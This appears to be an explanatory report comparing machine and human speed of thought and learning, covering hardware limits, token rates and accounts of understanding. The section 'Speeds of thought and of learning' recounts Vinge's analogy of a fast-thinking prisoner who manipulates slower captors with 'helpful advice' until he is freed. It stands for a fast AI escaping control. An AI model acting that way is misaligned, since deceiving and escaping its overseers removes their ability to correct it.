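# Could AI systems understand and learn faster than humans? Hardware speed, learning speed and tests with embodied systems

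## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim is that AI systems could understand and learn about the world faster than people do, because a computer's parts work far faster than nerve cells, and engineers can add more parts and copy the information stored in them. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have made versions of this claim since about 1950. Most were writing about other questions, such as whether machines could think at all or how soon they might overtake people, so the speed argument often takes up only a paragraph. The texts also differ on what exactly runs fast.

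"Faster" can mean different things even when comparing two people. Suppose two students are preparing for the same statistics exam. One needs ten worked examples to learn a method, studies two an evening from Monday, and has learned it by Friday. The other needs three hundred, but he starts on Monday afternoon, reads all night and has learned it by Tuesday morning. She learns thirty times faster if we count examples, but he finishes more than three days earlier. Neither measure shows who would do better on a kind of question that the course never covered. Comparisons between people and machines have the same problem, with more measures to choose from.

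### From Turing to Sotala

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) what it would take for a machine to pass as a person in a typed conversation. He noted that the parts of machines of his day that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He treated this surplus as a "margin of safety" against speed lost elsewhere, and did not conclude that machines would think faster. He thought it probably unnecessary to make machines any quicker, and saw programming as the hard part. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people would have needed fifty years to write the program, so as a shortcut he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

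Turing's assumptions about that education run against the claim. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the "child machine" would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He hoped to save time in finding a good child machine, because an experimenter who can see why a design is weak can improve it sooner than natural selection would. He also thought the teacher would need a language, because a pupil taught only by reward and punishment gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments.

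Turing was undecided about whether a machine needs a body to learn. Legs and eyes seemed inessential to him because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had learned through two-way communication with her teacher. But on the last page of his paper, he was unsure whether to start a machine on an abstract activity like chess or to give it the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He wanted people to try both.

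Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, estimated a much larger speed gap. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected large computers to run at a billion pulses a second by about 1980, and he put their likely speed advantage over the brain at about a millionfold. But by his figures, the human cortex has some five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working at the same time. So he thought that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity on backup, which a machine with reliable parts could perhaps do without.

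Readers remember Good mostly for the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. His view of learning was close to Turing's. He thought teaching a machine would resemble teaching a child, provided that the machine's network had suitable connections to its inputs and outputs. But he added that an instructor could rapidly teach a machine with a good command of language, and that the machine could later rapidly teach the instructor.

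In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. He expected a machine that ran such trials at much higher speed to open a similar gap over people. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks fast, and he doubted that speed alone would produce anything more, giving the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed.

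He also acknowledged how little anyone knew about the brain's hardware. He reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which would mean computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the simplest version of the argument that faster hardware would make an AI think faster. If someone builds a human-level AI and chipmakers then double the speed of the hardware, the same program will think twice as fast. After a few more doublings, it will be what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a mind with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. He later called this speed superintelligence, and used quality superintelligence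 for a mind about as fast as a human one but much more capable.

Bostrom also argued that AIs could learn quickly without thinking faster. Once one AI has mastered a field, others can load a copy of its learned connection strengths and skip the training. The first AI still has to learn, and for that he imagined something much like Turing's child, with cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs.

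Bostrom had estimated that human-level intelligence would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. By October 2005 an IBM supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, had passed the lower figure, and he noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 postscript he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than one half. The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence against the claim, since the lower figure may be too low and Bostrom had said all along that the right software would also be needed. It does suggest that nobody should predict when machines will think from hardware speed alone.

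In 2000 Bostrom also remarked that the planned Blue Gene would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. This difference matters for the doubling argument. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated serial power, which lets a mind think faster, from parallel power, which lets it follow more trains of thought at once. A mind with twice the serial power of a brain would think twice as many thoughts in the same time. Even a ten per cent advantage would give it the equivalent of more than an extra month of thinking each year. But Sotala pointed out that recent growth in computing had been increasingly parallel, and that a task that does not divide well may gain little from it.

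Sotala considered digital researchers who design faster computers and then run on them, which lets them design the next ones sooner. The time needed to build the computers could stop this acceleration. Like Bostrom, he also counted copying as an advantage. A person needs two or even three decades before doing productive work, while a digital mind could copy itself very quickly wherever hardware was available, and might also pass on individual skills.

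### Models and computation

Much of today's AI runs on neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The *weights* are the stored numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. During *training*, a program feeds the network examples, works out how the error in the network's output depends on each weight, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) mentions training with up to several hundred passes over all the training data. *Inference* means running the trained network on new input with its weights unchanged.

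How fast an AI system answers is a poor guide to how fast it learns. A chatbot may answer within seconds, but training one of the largest language models typically takes several months of continuous operation, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

Language models read and write *tokens*, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled by a US government commission, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model might handle as "un", "believe" and "able".

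A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The matrix calculations in a neural network typically involve multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a vast number of times. *FLOP/s* is the number of operations per second, a rate rather than an amount of work. (Older papers, including Sotala's, write FLOPS for the rate.) The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One chip working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need over 3,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, and a hundred thousand such chips, all running at that full rate, would need less than twelve days.

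### Speeds of thought and of learning

*Component speed* is how many times per second a basic element, such as a neuron or a transistor, can change state. This is the quantity Turing and Good compared. Describing what a whole system does with its components requires further terms.

Suppose a company runs one language model for a thousand users at once, and each new token of an answer takes 20 milliseconds. The model cannot start on a token until it has the previous one, so those 20 milliseconds are the *latency*, the time one step takes before a step that depends on it can begin. Each user gets 50 tokens a second. If a token counts as one step of thought, that is also the *serial speed*, the number of dependent steps the system completes in a second. *Throughput* is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. Here it is 50,000 tokens a second. If the company doubles its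 computers and its users, throughput doubles, but each answer takes as long as before.

The two students differ in a similar way. She has better *sample efficiency*, because she needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. He has better *wall-clock learning speed*, because he reaches that level in less calendar time, however many examples he uses. A narrower measure, *action efficiency*, is how few actions a learner needs to solve an unfamiliar environment by trial and error. Someone who gets a coffee out of an unfamiliar machine after four presses has higher action efficiency than someone who needs forty.

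Researchers who train models already measure these quantities separately. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that try to improve how a small language model trains, includes a task scored on FLOP per token, where fewer is better. The model must still predict text to a set standard, and the pool of training data is fixed at 631.2 million tokens. The score does not depend on hardware speed. A separate task, on memory use, has a fixed schedule of 600 seconds. An entry could use less computation without improving sample efficiency, or finish sooner only because it ran on better chips.

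An *embodied system* senses and acts through a body, so its actions change what it senses next. For example, a robot that pushes a cup may see it from a new side or see it fall. USCC includes self-driving cars and delivery drones as well as robots, and contrasts them with systems that operate only in software. A virtual robot in a virtual room also senses the results of its actions, but this report calls it a *simulated* embodied system and uses "embodied system" alone for physical machines. Engineers often train a robot's controller in simulation, and the *sim-to-real gap* is the drop in performance when that controller runs on the physical robot.

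*Understanding* is harder to define. A working definition is the ability to predict, explain and act well in new cases. This is close to the definition of intelligence that Good mentioned, the ability to adapt to new circumstances, and like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence it leaves open whether the system is conscious. Good also suggested a practical test, which was to play chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled before each game. In ordinary chess, a computer might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he thought a hollow victory. Shuffling the pieces gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes "parrot learning" of openings useless without changing the principles of chess.

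### The argument in five steps

With these terms the claim breaks down into an argument that one can check piece by piece:

1. Machine components are faster than neurons, and engineers can add more of them.
2. So machines can think faster than people.
3. Faster thought brings more understanding.
4. The same hardware makes learning faster.
5. What holds on a computer holds in the physical world.

None of the five writers laid out the whole sequence, and several doubted part of it. Any one step could be wrong even if the others are right.

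Good's worry about parallel work concerns the move from step 1 to step 2. A computer with very fast parts might need so many operations in a row for each thought that a person would still finish first. Conversely, a better method can reach an answer sooner on the same parts because it needs fewer operations. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

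Step 3 fails if thinking faster only brings a system to the same wrong conclusions sooner. In that case, steps 1 and 2 are true but do not establish the claim. A slow machine, on the other hand, might understand a great deal if each step in its thinking were good enough.

Step 4 does not depend on how fast a system thinks. A model could answer in a tenth of a second and still need so much experience that a child would learn the same skill in fewer days. A model could also think no faster than a person but learn sooner by Bostrom's route, in which one copy does the training for all the others.

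Step 5 depends on the speed of physical events, which faster chips don't change. A cup takes as long to fall for a robot as for a child, so a robot that learns by dropping cups has to wait for each one to land. This is part of why some researchers think that only embodied systems can properly test the claim. Even if the first four steps all held for a system in mathematics or chess, it could still be slow to learn how to clear a table.

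## Whether faster components make faster thought

A neuron fires a few hundred times a second at most, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. So machine parts are faster, as step 1 requires. Step 2 is less certain, because a thought takes many operations in a row and a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. In 2026 the fastest language models write a few hundred times faster than a person reads, which is a large lead but far smaller than the ten-million-fold gap between the parts.

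### Bostrom's five hardware advantages

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's fullest case for step 1, a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared neurons, which peak at about 200 Hz (cycles per second), with microprocessors of the time, which ran at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. He inferred that anything a brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred operations in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. Brains compensate by working in parallel, but many useful algorithms are hard to split into parts that can run at the same time.

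Signals also travel faster in a computer than in a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. If a signal must be able to go from any part of a system to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, a system working at nerve speed can be no more than about 60 centimetres across. Bostrom estimates that an electronic system using light could be the size of a dwarf planet.

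His other three advantages are the number of elements, storage and reliability. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, which have to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory, and one estimate puts an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, as Good had also noted, and microprocessors do not tire after a few hours' work.

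Only the speed of a mind's elements and signals directly affects how fast it could think. Adding elements mainly increases its throughput, and adding storage mainly lets it know more.

Even the ratio of processor speed to neuron speed depends on which firing rate is used for the neuron. Bostrom used the peak rate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives an average of only 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which would make the processor at least a billion times faster. Using the average instead of the peak raises the ratio a hundredfold or more, although the speed of human thought is the same in both cases.

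### How much computing a brain does

A machine also needs enough computing power to do a brain's work at all. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the amount needed.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and each carries perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts made its own count for a different purpose and got 18 to 640 trillion signals a second, which is within Carlsmith's range for signals.

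Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina. He trusted this method less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He derived an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He discussed the fourth method only briefly. It is based on the amount of communication within the brain.

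Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He cautioned that the science is far from settled and that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample.

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers thought that running a brain's algorithms would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would put them out of reach for the century. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, a reply to his blog post, treats the question as open. Two of the most brain-like image-recognition programs need a lot of computation, but this is weak evidence about how much such programs would need after industrial-scale investment.

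The human brain uses about 20 watts. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, compared it with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws 700 watts. If Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is right, the two do similar amounts of arithmetic per second, but the brain uses about a thirty-fifth of the power.

These figures measure throughput, not the time a single thought takes. One reader who replied to Erdil tried to infer speed from power density. By this reader's rough estimate, a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Engineers usually turn extra power into speed by raising the clock rate, so the reader concluded that anyone who gets the brain's computation to run on silicon should be able to run it several orders of magnitude faster.

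Some of that hundred-thousand-fold headroom would be lost because, by Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much energy per operation as a brain. The argument also assumes that data reach the circuits in time. Carlsmith warned that his estimates assume enough memory and fast enough access to it, and that these are often the real bottleneck. He gave the example of Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection.

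### The argument for ten thousand times

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concede that a transistor does less than a neuron, but argue that machines could still think far faster. They make the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explain it in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If imitating one spike takes 1,000 switches in sequence, each artificial neuron can get through the equivalent of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times faster than the brain.

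A thousand operations allow more computation than they seem to, because the argument counts only the switches that have to happen in a row. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or some 20,000 transistors. Most of them work in parallel, so the whole multiplication can take around eight clock ticks, and a thousand ticks leave room for over a hundred multiplications in sequence. The extra transistors cost money and use power, but they add little delay.

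The weaker point is that Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand operations represent only the signal that a spike carries and leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how much computation that takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. If it needed 100,000, the speed advantage would shrink to a hundredfold.

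They also say that they are asking what physics allows for a machine with a separate circuit for every neuron, not predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would need. They expect the brain's work to be much more parallel than serial, which helps their case because a machine can handle parallel work by adding circuits. In today's AI systems, by contrast, billions of weights share a limited number of arithmetic circuits, and this sharing causes most of the delay.

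### Erdil's fifty tokens a second

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. Erdil argued that a GPU's clock rate is a poor guide to how fast a model running on it can think. His example was Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but no useful piece of work finishes in one tick. Reading a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.

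A model's basic operation is a matrix multiplication, which combines a grid of weights with the input numbers. Even the smallest multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 clock ticks. One big enough to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds.

A large language model might have about 100 layers, with at least two matrix multiplications in each. Every multiplication needs the result of the one before, so the chip cannot do them all at once. This gives Erdil's estimate:

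200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

He assumed a design in which the attention part of each layer, which relates a token to earlier ones, runs at the same time as the rest of the layer. In the standard design, attention runs first, then the rest, which would roughly double the number of steps and halve the speed.

A GPU can work on many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but this raises only its throughput. Erdil estimated that a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough arithmetic to run one of these models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that AI models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. He preferred to compare total computation. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and he would accept that AIs' thinking had in some important sense become faster if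 all the world's AIs together far exceeded that figure.

The weak assumption in his calculation is that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds. That is the time when the chip is used efficiently, but a company could accept less efficient use in exchange for speed. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications per token would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second if the weights arrive in time. Each token would cost more because the arithmetic circuits would be idle for most of that time.

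Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and its partner TileRT have since reached about that speed, running a model with a trillion weights at over 1,000 tokens a second on an ordinary server with eight standard GPUs. The figure comes from the companies, but if it is right, the 2024 speed of 50 tokens a second reflected how companies ran GPUs rather than a limit of the hardware.

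### Could dedicated chips do better?

An engineer who works on AI chips agreed with Erdil's account of GPUs but thought that other hardware could be vastly faster. He imagined giving every connection in a model its own multiplying circuit, roughly as every connection in a brain has its own synapse. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 uses for multiplying. He calculated that the model would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

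Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit a machine this size. A network with 10¹⁵ connections would need about two square kilometres of silicon. Light takes over three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock signal could cross the machine no more than about 300,000 times a second. The engineer proposed dropping the shared clock and dividing the network among some 10,000 optically linked chips, with each layer on its own cluster. But each token would still have to pass through every layer in turn, so time spent on the links would add to the latency.

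The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine, because operators can earn more from the same silicon and power by running slower systems that share their hardware. His million-fold figure is therefore about as theoretical as Yudkowsky and Soares's. But chip designers have taken a step toward such a machine by moving a model's weights much closer to the circuits that use them.

### The memory limit

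Joyce Er's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) names memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from memory in a second, as the bottleneck for large models on GPUs. Er works for Cerebras, which sells a rival kind of chip, but anyone can check the claim with simple arithmetic.

To produce a token, the chips have to read every weight that the model uses for it. If the model uses N weights of b bytes each, and the memory delivers B bytes a second, the reading takes at least N × b ÷ B seconds. Tokens come one at a time, so:

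tokens per second ≤ B ÷ (N × b)

Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights. At one byte per weight, a chip has to read 31 gigabytes for each token. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads about 21.5 terabytes a second, judging by a comparison in a Cerebras talk covered in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That limits one GPU to about 690 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic circuits would not raise the limit.

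Older GPUs get fairly close to the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist's tests on three second-hand GPUs, each of which reads about 900 gigabytes a second. If each card holds different layers, only one works at a time, so three cards read no faster than one. A model with 27 billion weights could then produce at most 33 tokens a second, and it produced 24.3 in the test. Another model has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The cards had about a ninth as much to read, but the model ran only about four times faster, at 100.8 tokens a second, because other delays made up more of the time.

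Designers can get around this limit in several ways. They can store each weight in fewer bits, or build a model that uses only a few of its weights at a time, like the one in the hobbyist's test. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and have the large model check them all at once, so that reading the weights once may produce several tokens.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack links 256 chips that each hold about 500 megabytes of SRAM, a fast kind of memory built into the chip. Together the chips read 40,000 terabytes a second. At 31 gigabytes per token, the limit rises to about 1.3 million tokens a second.

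Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on this rack, about 1/376 of the limit. Each token took about 290 microseconds, though reading the weights at full bandwidth would take less than one microsecond. Arithmetic does not explain the remaining time either. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 62 billion in total, which the rack could in principle do in 0.2 microseconds.

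Much of the gap probably arises because each layer must wait for the previous one to finish, while the rack reaches 40 petabytes a second only when all 256 chips read at once. If the chips took turns, the rack would read at the speed of a single chip, about 156 terabytes a second. Reading the 31 gigabytes would then take about 200 microseconds, and the limit would fall to about 5,000 tokens a second.

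Engineers can avoid this by splitting each layer over many chips, but then the chips have to exchange results before the next layer can start. A message from one chip to another takes 350 nanoseconds. If the model had Erdil's 200 dependent multiplications and the chips exchanged results once after each, the messages alone would take 70 microseconds per token. In Nvidia's demonstration, the rack reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model. This is too fast for chips that take turns reading one byte per weight for every token, so Nvidia must have split layers over several chips, stored each weight in less than a byte, or produced several tokens each time the chips read the weights.

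Each request in the test came with a context of 100,000 tokens, so the chips had to read stored data about that text as well as the weights. Artificial Analysis sent only one request at a time, on a private service, so the result shows the highest speed a single user could get. The next-fastest service reached 870 tokens a second, but it was public and shared its hardware among customers, so the fourfold difference is not a fair comparison. The figure of 3,431 tokens a second also doesn't measure the rack's total throughput, which could be higher with many requests under way, because chips that had finished with one user's token could start on another's.

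The hobbyist's three old GPUs ran Gemma 4 31B at 20.9 tokens a second, so the rack was about 160 times faster. Clock rates have risen far less than that, so much of the gain must have come from using more chips and shortening the path between memory and the arithmetic units.

These figures also give a rough ceiling on the speed of much larger networks. Each chip in the rack can read its whole memory about 310,000 times a second, so a network that fills every chip cannot use all its weights more often than that, however many chips are added. This ceiling is about 1,600 times a neuron's peak rate, before counting any time for messages. It is well below Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 times because each chip shares its circuits among hundreds of millions of weights.

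### Speeds on offer in 2026

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model. The fast version writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, close to Erdil's figure from two years before. The fast version runs on Cerebras chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, which have 44 gigabytes of memory each and keep the model's weights on the chip.

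In December Amazon released a model called Ergo. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) gives its speed as over 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chip. It reaches up to 2,200 tokens a second on a new chip that keeps the model's weights in SRAM, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). Both numbers come from Amazon, which offers the faster mode only as a limited preview.

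Ergo is much bigger than Gemma 4 31B. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Amazon's new system reads 41 petabytes a second, enough for about 745,000 tokens a second at one byte per weight. The reported speed of up to 2,200 tokens a second is about 340 times lower, a gap similar to the one on Nvidia's rack, so reading the weights is no longer the main delay on either system.

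Writing tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same factor. Er reports that on a set of professional work tasks, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. If it wrote tokens 14 times as fast throughout, then about 12 per cent of the original time went on other things, such as running programs or waiting for files. Even if writing tokens took no time, the overall speedup would be less than ninefold.

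### Tokens, words and thoughts

Converting tokens to words makes these speeds comparable with people's. A token of English averages about three quarters of a word. Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or four a second, and talk at about 150 words a minute.

| System | Tokens a second | Words a second | Times faster than reading | Times faster than speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model on GPUs, Erdil's 2024 estimate | 50 | 38 | 9 | 15 |
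| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 560 | 140 | 225 |
| Ergo, fastest mode | 2,200 | 1,650 | 410 | 660 |
| Gemma 4 31B on the Groq 3 LPX rack | 3,431 | 2,570 | 640 | 1,030 |

For one of the most capable models, the ratio is between one and two hundred. The smallest model in the table is also the fastest, which fits Erdil's point that a company can always get faster tokens by accepting a weaker model. Even so, every ratio in the table is much closer to a hundred than to ten million.

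Erdil described 50 tokens a second as not far from human reading speed, but by this conversion it is nine times faster. His own, more cautious conversion gave about 20 words a second, which is still five times faster. Either difference is large over a working day, so it is fairer to say that the models of 2024 wrote several times faster than people read, though the advantage was much smaller than clock rates would suggest.

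*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in video games and memory contests, although the senses take in something like a billion bits a second. By the same reckoning, a model that writes 560 words a second produces about 2,800 bits a second, or 280 times as many as the typist.

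In a published reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate covers deliberate choices but leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. Someone who types while standing on a moving train is also keeping her balance, but the text she produces doesn't reflect that work. So 10 bits a second is a reasonable figure for people's deliberate output but a poor one for everything their brains do. The 280-fold ratio likewise applies only to deliberate output.

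The number of words or bits produced doesn't measure how much thought went into them. A chess player may look at the board for a minute and then say one word. A language model makes roughly the same pass through its layers to produce "the" as to produce the last digit of a hard sum, and it may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. A model that needs 6,000 tokens and generates 750 a second takes eight seconds to answer, so a person who sees the answer in three seconds has thought faster.

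The choice of unit can also favour the machine. If each dependent matrix multiplication counts as a step, instead of each token, Erdil's GPU completes 10,000 steps a second, compared with the hundred or so that Bostrom allowed the brain. By this measure, even the slowest system in the table is a hundred times faster than a person. But nobody knows whether one matrix multiplication contributes as much to solving a problem as one round of neurons firing.

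One of Erdil's readers suggested timing humans and language models on tasks both can do, and thought the models were already ten to a hundred times faster on those. Erdil objected that, by this measure, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The reader replied that the comparison should use the hardest tasks both can do. This seems the better test because it requires the same result from both, but its outcome depends on the task and when the test is run.

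In 1997, the best human players thought faster about chess than home computers did, although a home computer's processor ran at more than a hundred million cycles a second. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong that year as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Erdil argued that chess programs on home computers could also play at that level, but only with orders of magnitude more time than the human players had. Another reader doubted that extra time would have been enough, because a home computer might have had only 16 megabytes of memory to search with.

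## Whether faster thought brings better understanding

Extra thinking time helps a system that can already come up with the right idea and recognise it, but a system that can do neither mostly reaches the same wrong answers sooner. So step 3 of the argument, from faster thought to more understanding, holds only for some problems.

### A thousand years as a dog

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". He clearly doubted it, but added that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the mind first.

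The thought experiment assumes that a dog's limits come from how its mind works rather than how long it lives. That is plausible, but nobody can test it, and ordinary dogs are weak evidence. Dogs have collectively lived far more than a thousand years without proving a theorem, but each one starts from almost nothing, and a single very old dog with a good memory might do better. People with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a proof, so accumulated time made a great difference, at least for human minds.

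Vinge also thought that speed alone could be powerful. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does, so that one day for them is over 2,700 years for him. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. The prisoner would need ordinary human cunning and a lot of time, but no new kind of insight.

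### Speed and quality

Bostrom's terms "speed superintelligence" and "quality superintelligence" distinguish the prisoner's advantage from the rewired dog's. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter where Bostrom draws this distinction, compares the gap in quality to the gap between people and other animals.

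Bostrom thought the difference between fast minds and better minds might not last. They have different "direct reach", meaning that each is better at some tasks. But a fast mind could use its time to design a better mind, and a better mind could design faster hardware, so their "indirect reach" is the same. This assumes that the fast mind is already good enough to design a better one, which might be true of a sped-up engineer but presumably not of a sped-up dog.

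In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly distinguished two runaway processes, either of which could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, AI designers run on the faster processors they design, as Sotala's digital researchers do. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the endless series would fit into four years if physics allowed it. In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one.

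Chalmers also imagined machines gaining both speed and intelligence, with each generation twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, if anyone could measure intelligence on such a scale.

Chalmers stipulated, rather than argued, that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. He also chose to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, which fits awkwardly with that stipulation because a faster machine does better on any test with a time limit. His distinction between speed and intelligence shows that a forecast of processor speeds is not enough to predict an intelligence explosion, but it leaves open how much insight a fast mind could reach. He thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software.

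The history of science gives some idea of how much additional thinking achieves. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, which would leave the total number of major discoveries roughly flat. He blamed the way science spreads ideas, since researchers can read only so many papers. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said his first publishable experiment was simple and each later one was much harder.

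If the first explanation is right, a single fast mind would avoid part of the problem, because it would not have to wait for colleagues to notice its results. But if the second is right, it would reach the same hard problems sooner. The reader's figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they come from counts of famous discoveries, and those counts depend on what people later chose to celebrate.

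### Two accounts of understanding

Someone who has memorised a bus timetable can say when the next bus leaves, but someone who also knows the roads and how the company plans its routes can predict what will happen when a bridge closes. Philosophers disagree about whether the second person's advantage lies in what she can do or in what she has in her head.

On the first account, as in the working definition, understanding something means handling new cases of it correctly. A system that correctly answers every new question about the buses therefore understands them, regardless of how it works internally.

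*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends the second account, on which understanding means having a mental model of how something works. The model may be a diagram, a causal theory or a settled habit of noticing and inferring. It must preserve enough of the subject's structure to support prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. A student can get full marks in an exam without such a model. People care about the difference because a student who has the model is more likely to handle questions the exam did not include.

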